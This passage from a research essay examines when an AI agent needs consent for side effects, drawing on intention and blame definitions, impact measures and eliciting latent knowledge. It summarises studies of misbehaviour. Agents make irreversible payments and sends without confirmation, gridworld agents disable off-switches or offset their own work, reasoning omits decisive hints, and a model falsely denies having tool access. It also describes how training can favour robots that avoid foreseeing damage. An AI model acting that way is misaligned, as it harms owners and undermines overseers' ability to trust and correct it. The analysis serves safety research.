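Suppose the robot assigns 10 points to getting the bananas, minus 3 to spending the money, minus 1 to making the trip, and 0 to the scratch. Going is worth 6 points and staying is worth 0, so the robot goes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, test for intention by asking what the agent would do if some results were settled in advance. They fix an outcome at the value it would have had if the robot had gone, then work out how good staying would be. If staying is now at least as good as going, the robot was going for the sake of that outcome.

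| Outcome held as if the robot had gone | Value of staying | At least 6? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Payment | 10 − 3 = 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Scratch | 0 | No | No |

The payment counts as intended, although it lowers the robot's score, because it is the means to the bananas. If the shop got its 3 dollars and the bananas arrived anyway, the robot could skip the trip. A guaranteed scratch would give it no reason to stay at home. Guaranteeing both the bananas and the scratch would also make staying worth 10, but guaranteeing the bananas alone does the same, and the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that is enough.

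Sets of effects matter when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose the robot gets 20 points for a scratch because its maker sells flooring. Going is now worth 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. Staying is worth 10 if it only guarantees the bananas, and 18 if it only carries the same 0.9 chance of a scratch, so neither alone makes staying better than going. Both together make staying worth 28, so this robot intends both the bananas and the scratch.

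Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately. They start with how much more likely the action makes an outcome than some alternative would. Going raises the probability of a scratch from 0 to 0.9 compared with staying in. If the alternative would have cost the agent more, they multiply this increase by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is larger than the cost of any action and a larger N makes costs matter less. If the robot could have prevented the scratch by fetching a rug at an extra cost of 2 points, and N is 10, it is blameworthy to degree 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72 relative to that alternative. The overall degree is the highest for any alternative, which is 0.9 here because staying in costs nothing extra. The original robot is therefore highly blameworthy for a scratch it predicted but didn't intend.

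*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this test of intention. In its simplest version, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good once it was also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

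Ward and colleagues' full definition also corrects a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the particular result an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require it to be the best result the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The best result by that measure is that the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence. Under the older definition, the program intends the viewing only when the viewer falls asleep. The new definition counts the viewing as intended only in circumstances where the program's choice affects it.

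The correction has an odd effect on the banana errand, because it also requires the smallest set of *circumstances* that would make staying as good as going. Guaranteeing bananas only when the wheels have grit in them makes staying worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 6. The definition, strictly applied, implies that the robot intends to get bananas when its wheels are dirty but not when they are clean. The simpler version avoids this and is good enough for most errands.

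Either definition also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where hitting one person will stop it before it kills five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person diverting the trolley intends only the collision. If one variable covers both, that person intends the death. A model of the errand could also use one variable for both rolling down the hall and scratching it, or leave out the scratch.

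Ward and colleagues offer a version of their test that needs no access to the agent's model. An observer ensures that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If there are already bananas on the kitchen counter, the robot stays in, but if the floor is already scratched, it still goes out. This shows only that the robot doesn't intend the scratch, because a robot that expects to scratch the floor and doesn't care will behave exactly like one that has no idea it will. Consent depends on this difference, so somebody has to find out what the robot predicts.

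### The advantage of not looking

If consent has to cover only the effects a robot foresees, a robot with a worse model needs less permission. The banana robot could leave without asking if its model didn't predict the scratch. Training can produce such a model without anyone intending it. If developers reward a robot for finishing errands and penalise it for interrupting people, and it interrupts whenever it predicts damage, training will tend to favour models that don't predict damage.

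Ashton reports that courts sometimes treat a person's *wilful blindness*, the deliberate avoidance of incriminating knowledge, as equivalent to knowledge. American prosecutors have used the doctrine against company officers who delegated work to avoid learning about pollution offences. It would apply to a manufacturer that removed floor damage from its robot's model to reduce complaints about the robot's questions. It fits the robot itself less well, because a person who avoids the truth usually suspects it, and a robot with no variable for scratches can't suspect that it will cause them.

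One remedy is to require the robot to search for effects, up to a stated effort, before it acts, for example by simulating the errand repeatedly. An effect with a probability of 0.9 has only a 1% chance of not appearing in either of two independent runs. For an effect with a probability of 0.01, the robot needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An owner or regulator could set the number of runs according to how bad the possible damage is, and check the logs afterwards. But a simulator that doesn't model grit will never produce a scratch, however many times it runs. The duty must therefore include inspecting real conditions, starting with the robot's wheels. It should also specify what to search for, because otherwise the robot could complete the required runs by simulating only the shop.

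A foreseeability standard instead judges the robot by what it should have predicted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings about patients with a certain heart condition. When such a patient dies, they assess the doctor's blame using the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. English law once applied a similar standard to murder. In 1960, in *DPP v Smith*, the House of Lords treated a driver who had killed a policeman as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967, but the standard still applies to negligence, which concerns whether someone was careless.

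The standard of what someone ought to have known is harder to apply to machines. Ashton observes that people can judge this about each other because they share so much experience, whereas algorithms come in many designs and may lack any given piece of common sense. The robot also can't use the standard while deciding, since it would have to know what it had overlooked. Its makers can apply the standard before selling the robot. They could run it through a hundred furnished halls, compare its forecasts with those of a much better model or of flooring experts, and refuse to sell it if it missed too much.

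Developers could also penalise avoidable surprise. A standard penalty for a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the floor is scratched, a robot that gave the scratch a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gave it 0.9 gets 0.1. Predicting damage everywhere doesn't help, because a forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 2.3 when the floor stays unscratched.

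A robot that has predicted a scratch with probability 0.9 could improve its score by making sure the scratch happens. The penalty for inaccurate forecasts should therefore train only the part of the system that makes forecasts, not the part that chooses actions. Someone else also has to inspect the floor, because the robot won't record damage it failed to predict if it never looks back down the hall.

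The duty to search is the only one of these remedies that a robot can follow before it moves, so a consent rule should include it. Under that rule, the robot's permission doesn't cover a material effect that the required search would have revealed. The robot's makers can use the other remedies to find out whether it searched in the right places.

### Whether current agents know what their tools do

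Software agents act by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, delete a file or place an order. To ask for consent at the right moments, an agent has to know which calls it can't undo. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small open models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, know this. They built a simulated office with 18 tools and classified each tool by its effect. A *destructive* call is one that nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. They instructed the models to get confirmation before any irreversible action but, in the main experiments, did not label the tools. A program then replayed each model's calls and counted the violations.

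Qwen3-4B, the main model, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. After fine-tuning on correct examples, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop with 17 tools absent from training. The original model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while two fine-tuned versions made 24 and 37. When a user asked to buy something, both fine-tuned versions paid without asking in at least 13 of 28 tasks, and if the user then objected to the wording of the reply, the models paid again. Violations also rose after fine-tuning in three other small models, from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39.

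The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to ask before using tools with certain names, rather than before doing something irreversible. When Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tool names in training, violations in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. A version trained on pairs of good and bad actions committed only 5, but it completed fewer of the shopping tasks than the original model.

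These results measure whether a model asks, which isn't quite the same as whether it knows what its action will cause. The original Qwen3-4B usually asked before spending money, so it probably understood something about purchases, and fine-tuning may have changed its habits without removing that knowledge. The models are also far weaker than the leading ones, but stronger agents make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that frontier agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. An agent that sends a second payment because it hasn't heard back about the first may know what payments do, but it predicts the result incorrectly because it is mistaken about the current state of the account.

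Tools could supply some of the missing knowledge. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, though only as a hint. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a census by Trofimov and Novikov (2026) of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels are widespread but too coarse to describe what a call does. For example, the owner of a mailbox can't learn from a "destructive" label which messages the tool will delete.

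### Getting a model to report what it predicts

In a murder case Ashton quotes, the judge told jurors that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he had intended. Ashton expected algorithms to be easier, since an investigator can read their forecasts. That works for the banana model above, where the probability of grit is a number on a list. It is harder with a large neural network, because none of its billions of numbers is labelled as the probability of a scratch.

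The obvious alternative is to ask the model. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, explained why this may fail in the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and people use its predictions to choose how to operate the vault. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so they still show it in place. The AI's internal model could represent the theft even though the video it predicted showed the diamond in place. The problem is how to train the AI to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

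People can train the AI on questions whose answers they know, but two strategies would then do equally well. The AI could report what its model represents, or it could work out what a person watching the cameras would believe and report that. The strategies give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases the trainers don't know the right answer. An owner who trained the banana robot with a hall camera would have the same problem. A robot that reports scratches and a robot that reports *visible* scratches would get identical marks until one of them damaged the floor behind the coat stand, where the camera can't see.

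Later work has had some success in reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier could still often identify the right answer from the models' internal activity. By their measure, the best method recovered 89% of the accuracy that the wrong answers had lost, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A similar method might reveal damage that a robot foresaw but didn't mention. However, the researchers needed to know the right answers both to train the classifier and to check it.

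A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it knows than it appears. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If a robot's reasoning can omit something that determined its choice, it could easily omit a scratch the robot knew it would cause but that didn't affect the choice.

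An experiment by Ward and colleagues on GPT-4 shows how hard it is to interpret a single answer. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Two explanations fit these answers. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named the explosive, or it may have recognised them from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording. It foresaw what the user would learn only if the second explanation is correct.

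A model's statements about itself can also be habits picked up in training. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's models was trained on public data in which assistants often decline requests. On a standard test, it answered 374 of 400 questions without using the tool provided, and 255 of those answers included the false statement that it had no access to the tool. A robot's assurance that "This won't damage your floor" could also be a habit from training.

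Somebody can move the coat stand, look for scratches on the floor and correct the robot, and after enough corrections its reports about scratches should deserve some trust. That trust doesn't automatically extend to effects that nobody in the house can check. If the robot reports that changing the router's settings won't affect the owner's privacy, its good record with floors is weak evidence that it is right.

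## Separating an action's effects from background change

The banana robot is as certain that it will change later hurricanes as it is that it will spend the 3 dollars. A consent rule needs a way to exclude effects like the hurricanes while still covering effects like the scratched floor.

Demski noticed that *impact measures* have a similar difficulty. An impact measure scores how much an action changes the world, so that an AI system can avoid large changes, whereas informed consent depends on how far the change fits what a person expects. Demski's intuition is that neither should give much weight to a butterfly effect, because hurricanes will destroy cities whatever the robot does, and its trip only changes which ones. But suppose the robot walked to the shop in exactly the way needed to set off a series of severe hurricanes, and they led to an economic collapse that would not otherwise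 have happened. Demski thinks the owner would have to consent to that separately, even though the robot bought the same bananas.

### Penalties and baselines

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that a powerful AI should maximise

U = u − μR

where u scores its task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The task score has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so success at the task can pay for only a limited amount of impact. To measure impact, they compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

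*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of a side-effect penalty into two choices. The designer chooses a *baseline*, which is the state or course of events to compare the result with, and a measure of how far the result deviates from it. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the deviation multiplied by a weight, β. With a well-chosen β, a robot walks round a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour loses little reward, but can still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

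The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the robot set out. It counts every later change against the robot, even the movement of a clock's hands, so the robot has an incentive to prevent change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner. With a starting-state baseline and a measure that penalised lost options, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. The researchers call this *interference*. A robot sent out for bananas might likewise hide the biscuits before leaving, so that the owner couldn't eat them while it was out.

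The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to intervene. But when the robot's task is to prevent something, this baseline can give it a reason to undo its own work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an unbroken vase counts as a continuing deviation, and the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*. The banana robot could likewise bring the bananas home, collect its reward and throw them away, because without the trip there would have been no bananas in the kitchen.

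To remove this incentive, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing from the state after the action and from the state after inaction, then compare the two futures.

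*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where that remedy doesn't fully work. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the robot for opening the door, even though it has to open it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline gives it a reason, because the vase survives in the world where the robot never moved.

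Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the ordinary inaction baseline in 2020. To prevent harmful offsetting, they proposed that the task reward specify which effects the task is meant to produce, for example by giving reward for as long as the vase stays whole. This leaves more for the person who writes the reward to specify, but it is easier to specify what a robot should achieve than everything it should leave alone.

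Doing nothing is also an odd standard for some machines. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a car crashes if its driver does nothing on a winding road. Under stepwise inaction, an AI driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

### Three ways to measure a change

An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It has a serious fault: once the agent has done anything irreversible, the score is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* was designed to correct this. Let N(x; y) be the number of steps an agent takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

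reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ⁽ˣ﹔ʸ⁾]

where E is the expected value, the maximum is over the agent's possible policies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. A state the agent can never reach scores 0, and the state it is already in scores 1. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and S is the set of all states, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′; z) − reach(s; z), 0)

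summed over every state z in S. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

For example, suppose a house has a hall floor and a kitchen floor, each either clean or scratched, and the robot can be at home or at the shop, which gives 8 states. Suppose also that γ is 1 and the robot can't repair floors. From the baseline, where both floors are clean, it can reach all 8 states. After scratching the hall floor, it can reach only the 4 states where that floor is scratched, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it scratches the kitchen floor as well, it can reach only 2 states, and the penalty is 6/8 = 0.75. The simpler measure would give 1 in both cases.

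Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, discounted over time, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

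SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Here r is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the banana robot's auxiliary goals are an unmarked floor, money in the purse and a view of the street. If it stays in, it can expect 10, 10 and 2 points. If it goes out, it can expect 1, 9 and 5. The penalty is 9 + 1 + 3 = 13 and the scale is 22. With a λ of 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, setting out lowers the robot's reward by about 0.40 points. The better view adds to the penalty just as a worse one would. Turner and colleagues included gains because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent hide from people who are about to switch it off, since hiding preserves its ability to pursue almost any goal.

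The *future-tasks* method starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent gets extra reward for remaining able to do a randomly chosen next task. Each possible task i consists of reaching some goal state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this takes from state s. The extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

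where F(i) is the probability of task i, β is the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. On its own this brings interference back, because an agent that might one day need the sushi has a reason to keep it from the diner. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task and is now in state s′. They replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), so the real agent gets credit for a task only when the idle one could also have finished it. If the diner would have eaten the sushi by default, the idle agent can never reach a goal that involves the sushi, and the real agent gains nothing by taking it. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have certain results. In that case the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

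### Tests in miniature worlds

Researchers tested all three methods in gridworlds, which are simulations of a few squares where an agent can move in four directions or wait. In the 2018 experiments, agents scored 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe behaviour, and each result was an average over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant test, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with a starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so penalising changes from the starting state was worse than having no penalty. In the vase test, the discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 with the ordinary inaction baseline, but every measure did well with the stepwise one.

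Turner and colleagues used five tests, covering irreversible damage, injury to a person, resistance to shutdown, offsetting and interference. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. The original version of relative reachability failed the shutdown and offsetting tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent could simulate the future, but a version without a simulator disabled its off-switch. The auxiliary rewards were random, and five were enough in the irreversible damage test. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also reports that random auxiliary rewards produced careful behaviour. This seems to be because different goals depend on many of the same options. For example, pushing a crate into a corner interferes with most tasks that involve the crate.

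The 2020 experiments counted unwanted events per episode. In the box test, the agent must push a box aside without trapping it in a corner, and in the coin test, it must collect two coins without trapping either of two boxes.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken from diner | Vase broken | Box trapped | Boxes trapped, coin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
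| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for being able to return to the start does not discourage side effects when the task itself prevents a return. Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so the agent has already lost that reward and loses nothing more by trapping the boxes. The future-tasks method avoided this problem, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three coins and three boxes. When a neural network approximated the calculation, the agent trapped an average of 1.04 boxes per episode.

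Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that important problems with these methods remained unsolved. Researchers have since extended the ideas from gridworlds to software agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced the auxiliary rewards with scores from overseer models and adjusted the penalty's weight after each outcome, which kept ethical violations in a text game close to a chosen rate. Kovalenko and Redchych label tools with their effects, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate tool calls by whether anyone can reverse them. Both papers cite relative reachability as earlier work on the problem they address.

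### Hurricanes with and without the errand

None of the gridworlds includes a chaotic process such as weather, but Armstrong and Levinstein did consider such processes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day, and because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins the election instead of Bob. They still call this a low impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close election. They suggest looking at the changes someone could have predicted in advance from knowing that the AI was on.

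Suppose there are 100 cities, and in some distant hurricane season each has a 1% chance of destruction whether or not the robot goes shopping for bananas today. The expected number of destroyed cities is one either way, but the storms will actually destroy city 37 if the robot goes and city 82 if it stays.

If we compare the two actual futures and count the cities whose fate differs, the trip scores 2. Over many such seasons, with the storms in one future unrelated to those in the other, the average score is 100 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98. If we compare the robot's predictions instead, we add up the differences between each city's chance of destruction with the trip and without it. Every city has a 1% chance in both cases, so the score is 0.

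Suppose the robot steers its trip so that every city's risk of destruction rises to 1.5%, which raises the expected number of destroyed cities from 1.0 to 1.5.

| What we compare | Ordinary trip | Steered trip |
|---|---|---|
| The two actual futures, on average | 1.98 | 2.47 |
| The robot's predictions | 0 | 0.5 |

Comparing actual futures barely distinguishes a harmless errand from one that destroys an extra city half the time. Comparing predictions separates the two completely, and gives the same answer as Demski about which errand needs separate consent.

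A robot can make this comparison only if it can predict the future in which it stays at home. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a way to get such a forecast from an AI that only makes predictions. People ask the AI what will happen assuming its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes the output immediately. The paper warns that if the assumed situation contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could appear valid. A household robot that has gone shopping every morning may have a similar problem, since it has little evidence about mornings when it stayed in.

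Comparing predictions can also be too lenient. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples from 2020, a robot is in a room where it should do nothing. A person walks in, and 10% of the time they knock over a vase. The robot should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. But if it kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would be unchanged and the robot's score would be 0. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the robot's result with what would have happened on that occasion, holding the random events fixed. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

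This works for the vase but not for the hurricanes. Even if every random event in the atmosphere were held fixed, the robot's footsteps would change where the storms went, and the score would return to 2. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm in a way that has a similar consequence. The definition starts from a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome and uses the AI's internal model to calculate the expected harm if the AI had decided otherwise. If the baseline is staying in, the trip gives each city that would have survived a 1% chance of being destroyed. The expected harm is about 0.99 cities, and the definition does not subtract any city the trip would save.

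A possible compromise is to hold fixed whatever the robot's model treats as independent of its action, such as whether a person was about to walk in, and average over everything the action might disturb. The robot in the room would then be responsible for every vase it broke, and the banana robot would not be responsible for the hurricanes. The result would depend on which events the model treated as independent, and strictly speaking, the robot's movements might also affect when people walk into rooms.

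### A better forecaster has more to disclose

With a perfect weather model, the robot predicts that city 37 will be destroyed if it goes to buy bananas and that city 82 will be destroyed if it stays. The two predictions differ by 1 for each of those cities and by 0 for the others, so an ordinary shopping trip scores 2.

The score rises gradually as the forecast improves. Suppose the robot gives 10% of its probability to the perfect forecast and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the cities. City 37's chance of destruction is then 0.109 with the trip and 0.009 without it, city 82's chances are the reverse, and the score is 0.2. If the robot gives the perfect forecast 50%, the score is 1. There is no threshold of foresight at which the robot starts to need consent for the hurricanes. It needs more consent for the same walk to the shop as its predictions improve.

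Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if an AI has difficulty predicting something, its predictions with and without its own action are likely to be close together. They count this as an advantage because it helps to separate inadvertent impacts from deliberate ones. It does help with the hurricanes, but a robot that knows nothing about grit also scores 0 for the scratch, so it still needs the duty to search for effects.

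A robot that is better at predicting its effects has to ask consent for more of them. This may seem unfair, but the same is true of doctors. If a drug harms one patient in a hundred and nobody can tell which, a doctor can tell each patient about a 1% risk. Once a genetic test identifies who will react badly, the doctor can tell that patient that the drug will harm them, even though the treatment is the same.

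The perfect forecaster is in a worse position than the doctor, who can withhold the drug. If the robot stays in, city 82 is destroyed, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the harm, and the robot could hardly ask every resident of both cities for consent in time. An impact measure hides this symmetry between the two options by treating one as the baseline and scoring it 0.

A perfect forecaster could also look for a route that leaves no city destroyed. Compared with staying in, this changes the fate of city 82, so the score is 1. A measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, would give 0. Most owners would gladly agree to the detour, but they would presumably want to know that it was saving a city, especially if it delayed the bananas. This is a reason to count gains as well as losses when seeking consent, and it is separate from Turner and colleagues' reason, which concerns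 shutdown.

### Choosing what to count

The perfect forecaster scores 2 because we counted city by city. If we count only the total number of destroyed cities, it predicts 1 with the trip and 1 without, so the score is 0 again. Demski seems to favour counting the total, since he would penalise a trip that foreseeably changed the overall pattern of hurricanes enough to affect other important things. The robot then avoids a penalty, but the residents of city 37 would probably disagree that nothing important had changed.

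Comparing a future with the robot's trip to one without it requires summarizing each, because complete descriptions would always differ in whether the robot went out. Armstrong and Levinstein found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite for this reason when one compares a world where the AI is on with one where it is off.

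A poor summary can miss a catastrophe. Suppose the robot finds a route that leaves each city's risk at 1% but links the risks, so that there is a 1% chance of losing all 100 cities and a 99% chance of losing none. Each city's probability and the expected total of 1.0 are unchanged, so both ways of counting give 0. But the chance of losing more than ten cities at once has risen from less than one in 100 million to one in 100. Such a loss might cause Demski's economic collapse, and the robot would detect the increased risk only if "more than ten cities" were on its list.

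Armstrong and Levinstein propose listing so many variables, millions or billions of them, that nobody has to choose them well. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that tried to take over the world would disturb some of these variables. The simplest penalty they propose is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values. This works for the tied risks to 100 cities, where the probability that no city falls goes from 0.37 to 0.99, giving a penalty of 0.62. But with a billion variables, every exact combination has a tiny probability with or without the AI, so the largest difference may be tiny too, however much the world has changed. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of this penalty could work.

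They also propose using a large set of utility functions, ideally covering everything people may care about, and requiring that the AI make little expected difference to any of them. This comes close to value learning, and the AI or another very capable system might choose the set. But it requires less than ambitious value learning because it needs only a list of things people might value, not a ranking. Including something by mistake makes the AI too cautious, while omitting something is dangerous only if it can change without affecting anything on the list.

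A crude list of auxiliary goals may be good enough for an impact measure, because the measure is meant to catch very large changes, which disturb almost everything. Turner and colleagues' success with random rewards supports this. A consent rule also has to pick out small changes. If the robot's auxiliary goals are cleaning, fetching and carrying, a scratch on the hall floor hardly affects any of them, since the robot can still roll over it easily. The scratch matters because the owner laid the floor with their late father, and a list of random goals is unlikely to reveal this.

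The consent rule also requires the list of effects to be short. An AI can check a billion variables, but an owner who has to hear about the air pressure in Dhaka will stop listening before the robot mentions the floor. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that human feedback could supply weights for the states people care about most. With such weights, the robot could leave out the air pressure and tell the owner about the floor. Learning the weights brings back a smaller form of value learning, because the robot has to know which effects matter to the owner. It can still leave the owner to decide whether getting the bananas justifies scratching the floor.

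### Whose options, and whose expectations

Impact measures also do not account for who bears a change. Relative reachability measures which states the *agent* can reach. If the robot in the two-floor house could sand and varnish, it would receive no penalty for scratching the floor when γ is 1, even if the owner came home to find the scratch. The penalty for a scratch would also be the same in the owner's hall as in the neighbour's, whether or not the owner had said the floor was due for sanding.

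Several later papers make the first of these criticisms. *Be Considerate* (2021) objects that some work on side effects considers only the agent's own future abilities. Its method trains agents to consider the welfare and future abilities of others as well, and lets designers weight people or groups differently. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method protect only the agent's own future options. It instead makes protecting the person in the agent's care the first priority, as a constraint within which all other objectives operate. Consent works more like this constraint than like a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. A robot that lacks permission to scratch a floor may not do so, however much the bananas are worth.

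Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power for each person. For every goal the person might have, they estimate the discounted probability C that the person would attain it, given a model of how people behave. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

summed over all the possible goals, where ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of 8 goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If the scratch takes away one of the owner's 8 goals, the owner has log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A customer who had only two goals, one of them involving bananas, would fall from 1 bit to 0.

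This measure shows who loses and how much, and its model of human behaviour can include what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect of others. But Heitzig and Potham want an AI to increase people's power, and it could do that without their permission. For example, a robot could give its owner more options by moving their savings to an account with easier access, and the owner might still be outraged that it hadn't asked.

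Comparing the robot's errand with the owner going to the shop in person gets closer to consent. This baseline adapts a proposal by Kosoy (2021), mentioned in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands decisions to the human. Kosoy's proposal isn't about side effects, but the same kind of comparison can be applied to them. The owner would also spend 3 dollars, leave fewer bananas for the next customer and disturb the weather, but the owner's shoes would not scratch the floor. The scratches therefore come from having a robot do the errand, and an owner is least likely to have thought about effects of that kind. The comparison fails when the owner couldn't have done the job at all, or would have done it badly. It can also miss effects the owner would object to, since an owner who always scratches the floor with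 a shopping trolley might still object to the robot doing so.

### A score for surprise

We can also use the owner's expectations directly. For each effect i, let Δpᵢ be the amount by which the robot thinks its trip raises the probability of the effect, and let Δqᵢ be the amount by which the owner thinks so. Let wᵢ be how much the effect matters to the owner. A simple score for the gap between them is

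G = Σ wᵢ × |Δpᵢ − Δqᵢ|

This formula is only a sketch. In the banana errand, suppose the weights are in dollars and the owner thinks there is a 1% chance of a scratch.

| Effect | Δp | Δq | Weight | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has 3 dollars less | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The hall floor gets a scratch | 0.9 | 0.01 | 40 | 35.6 |
| Cities destroyed, ordinary trip | 0 for each city | 0 | W per city | 0 |
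| Cities destroyed, steered trip | 0.005 for each of 100 cities | 0 | W per city | 0.5 × W |

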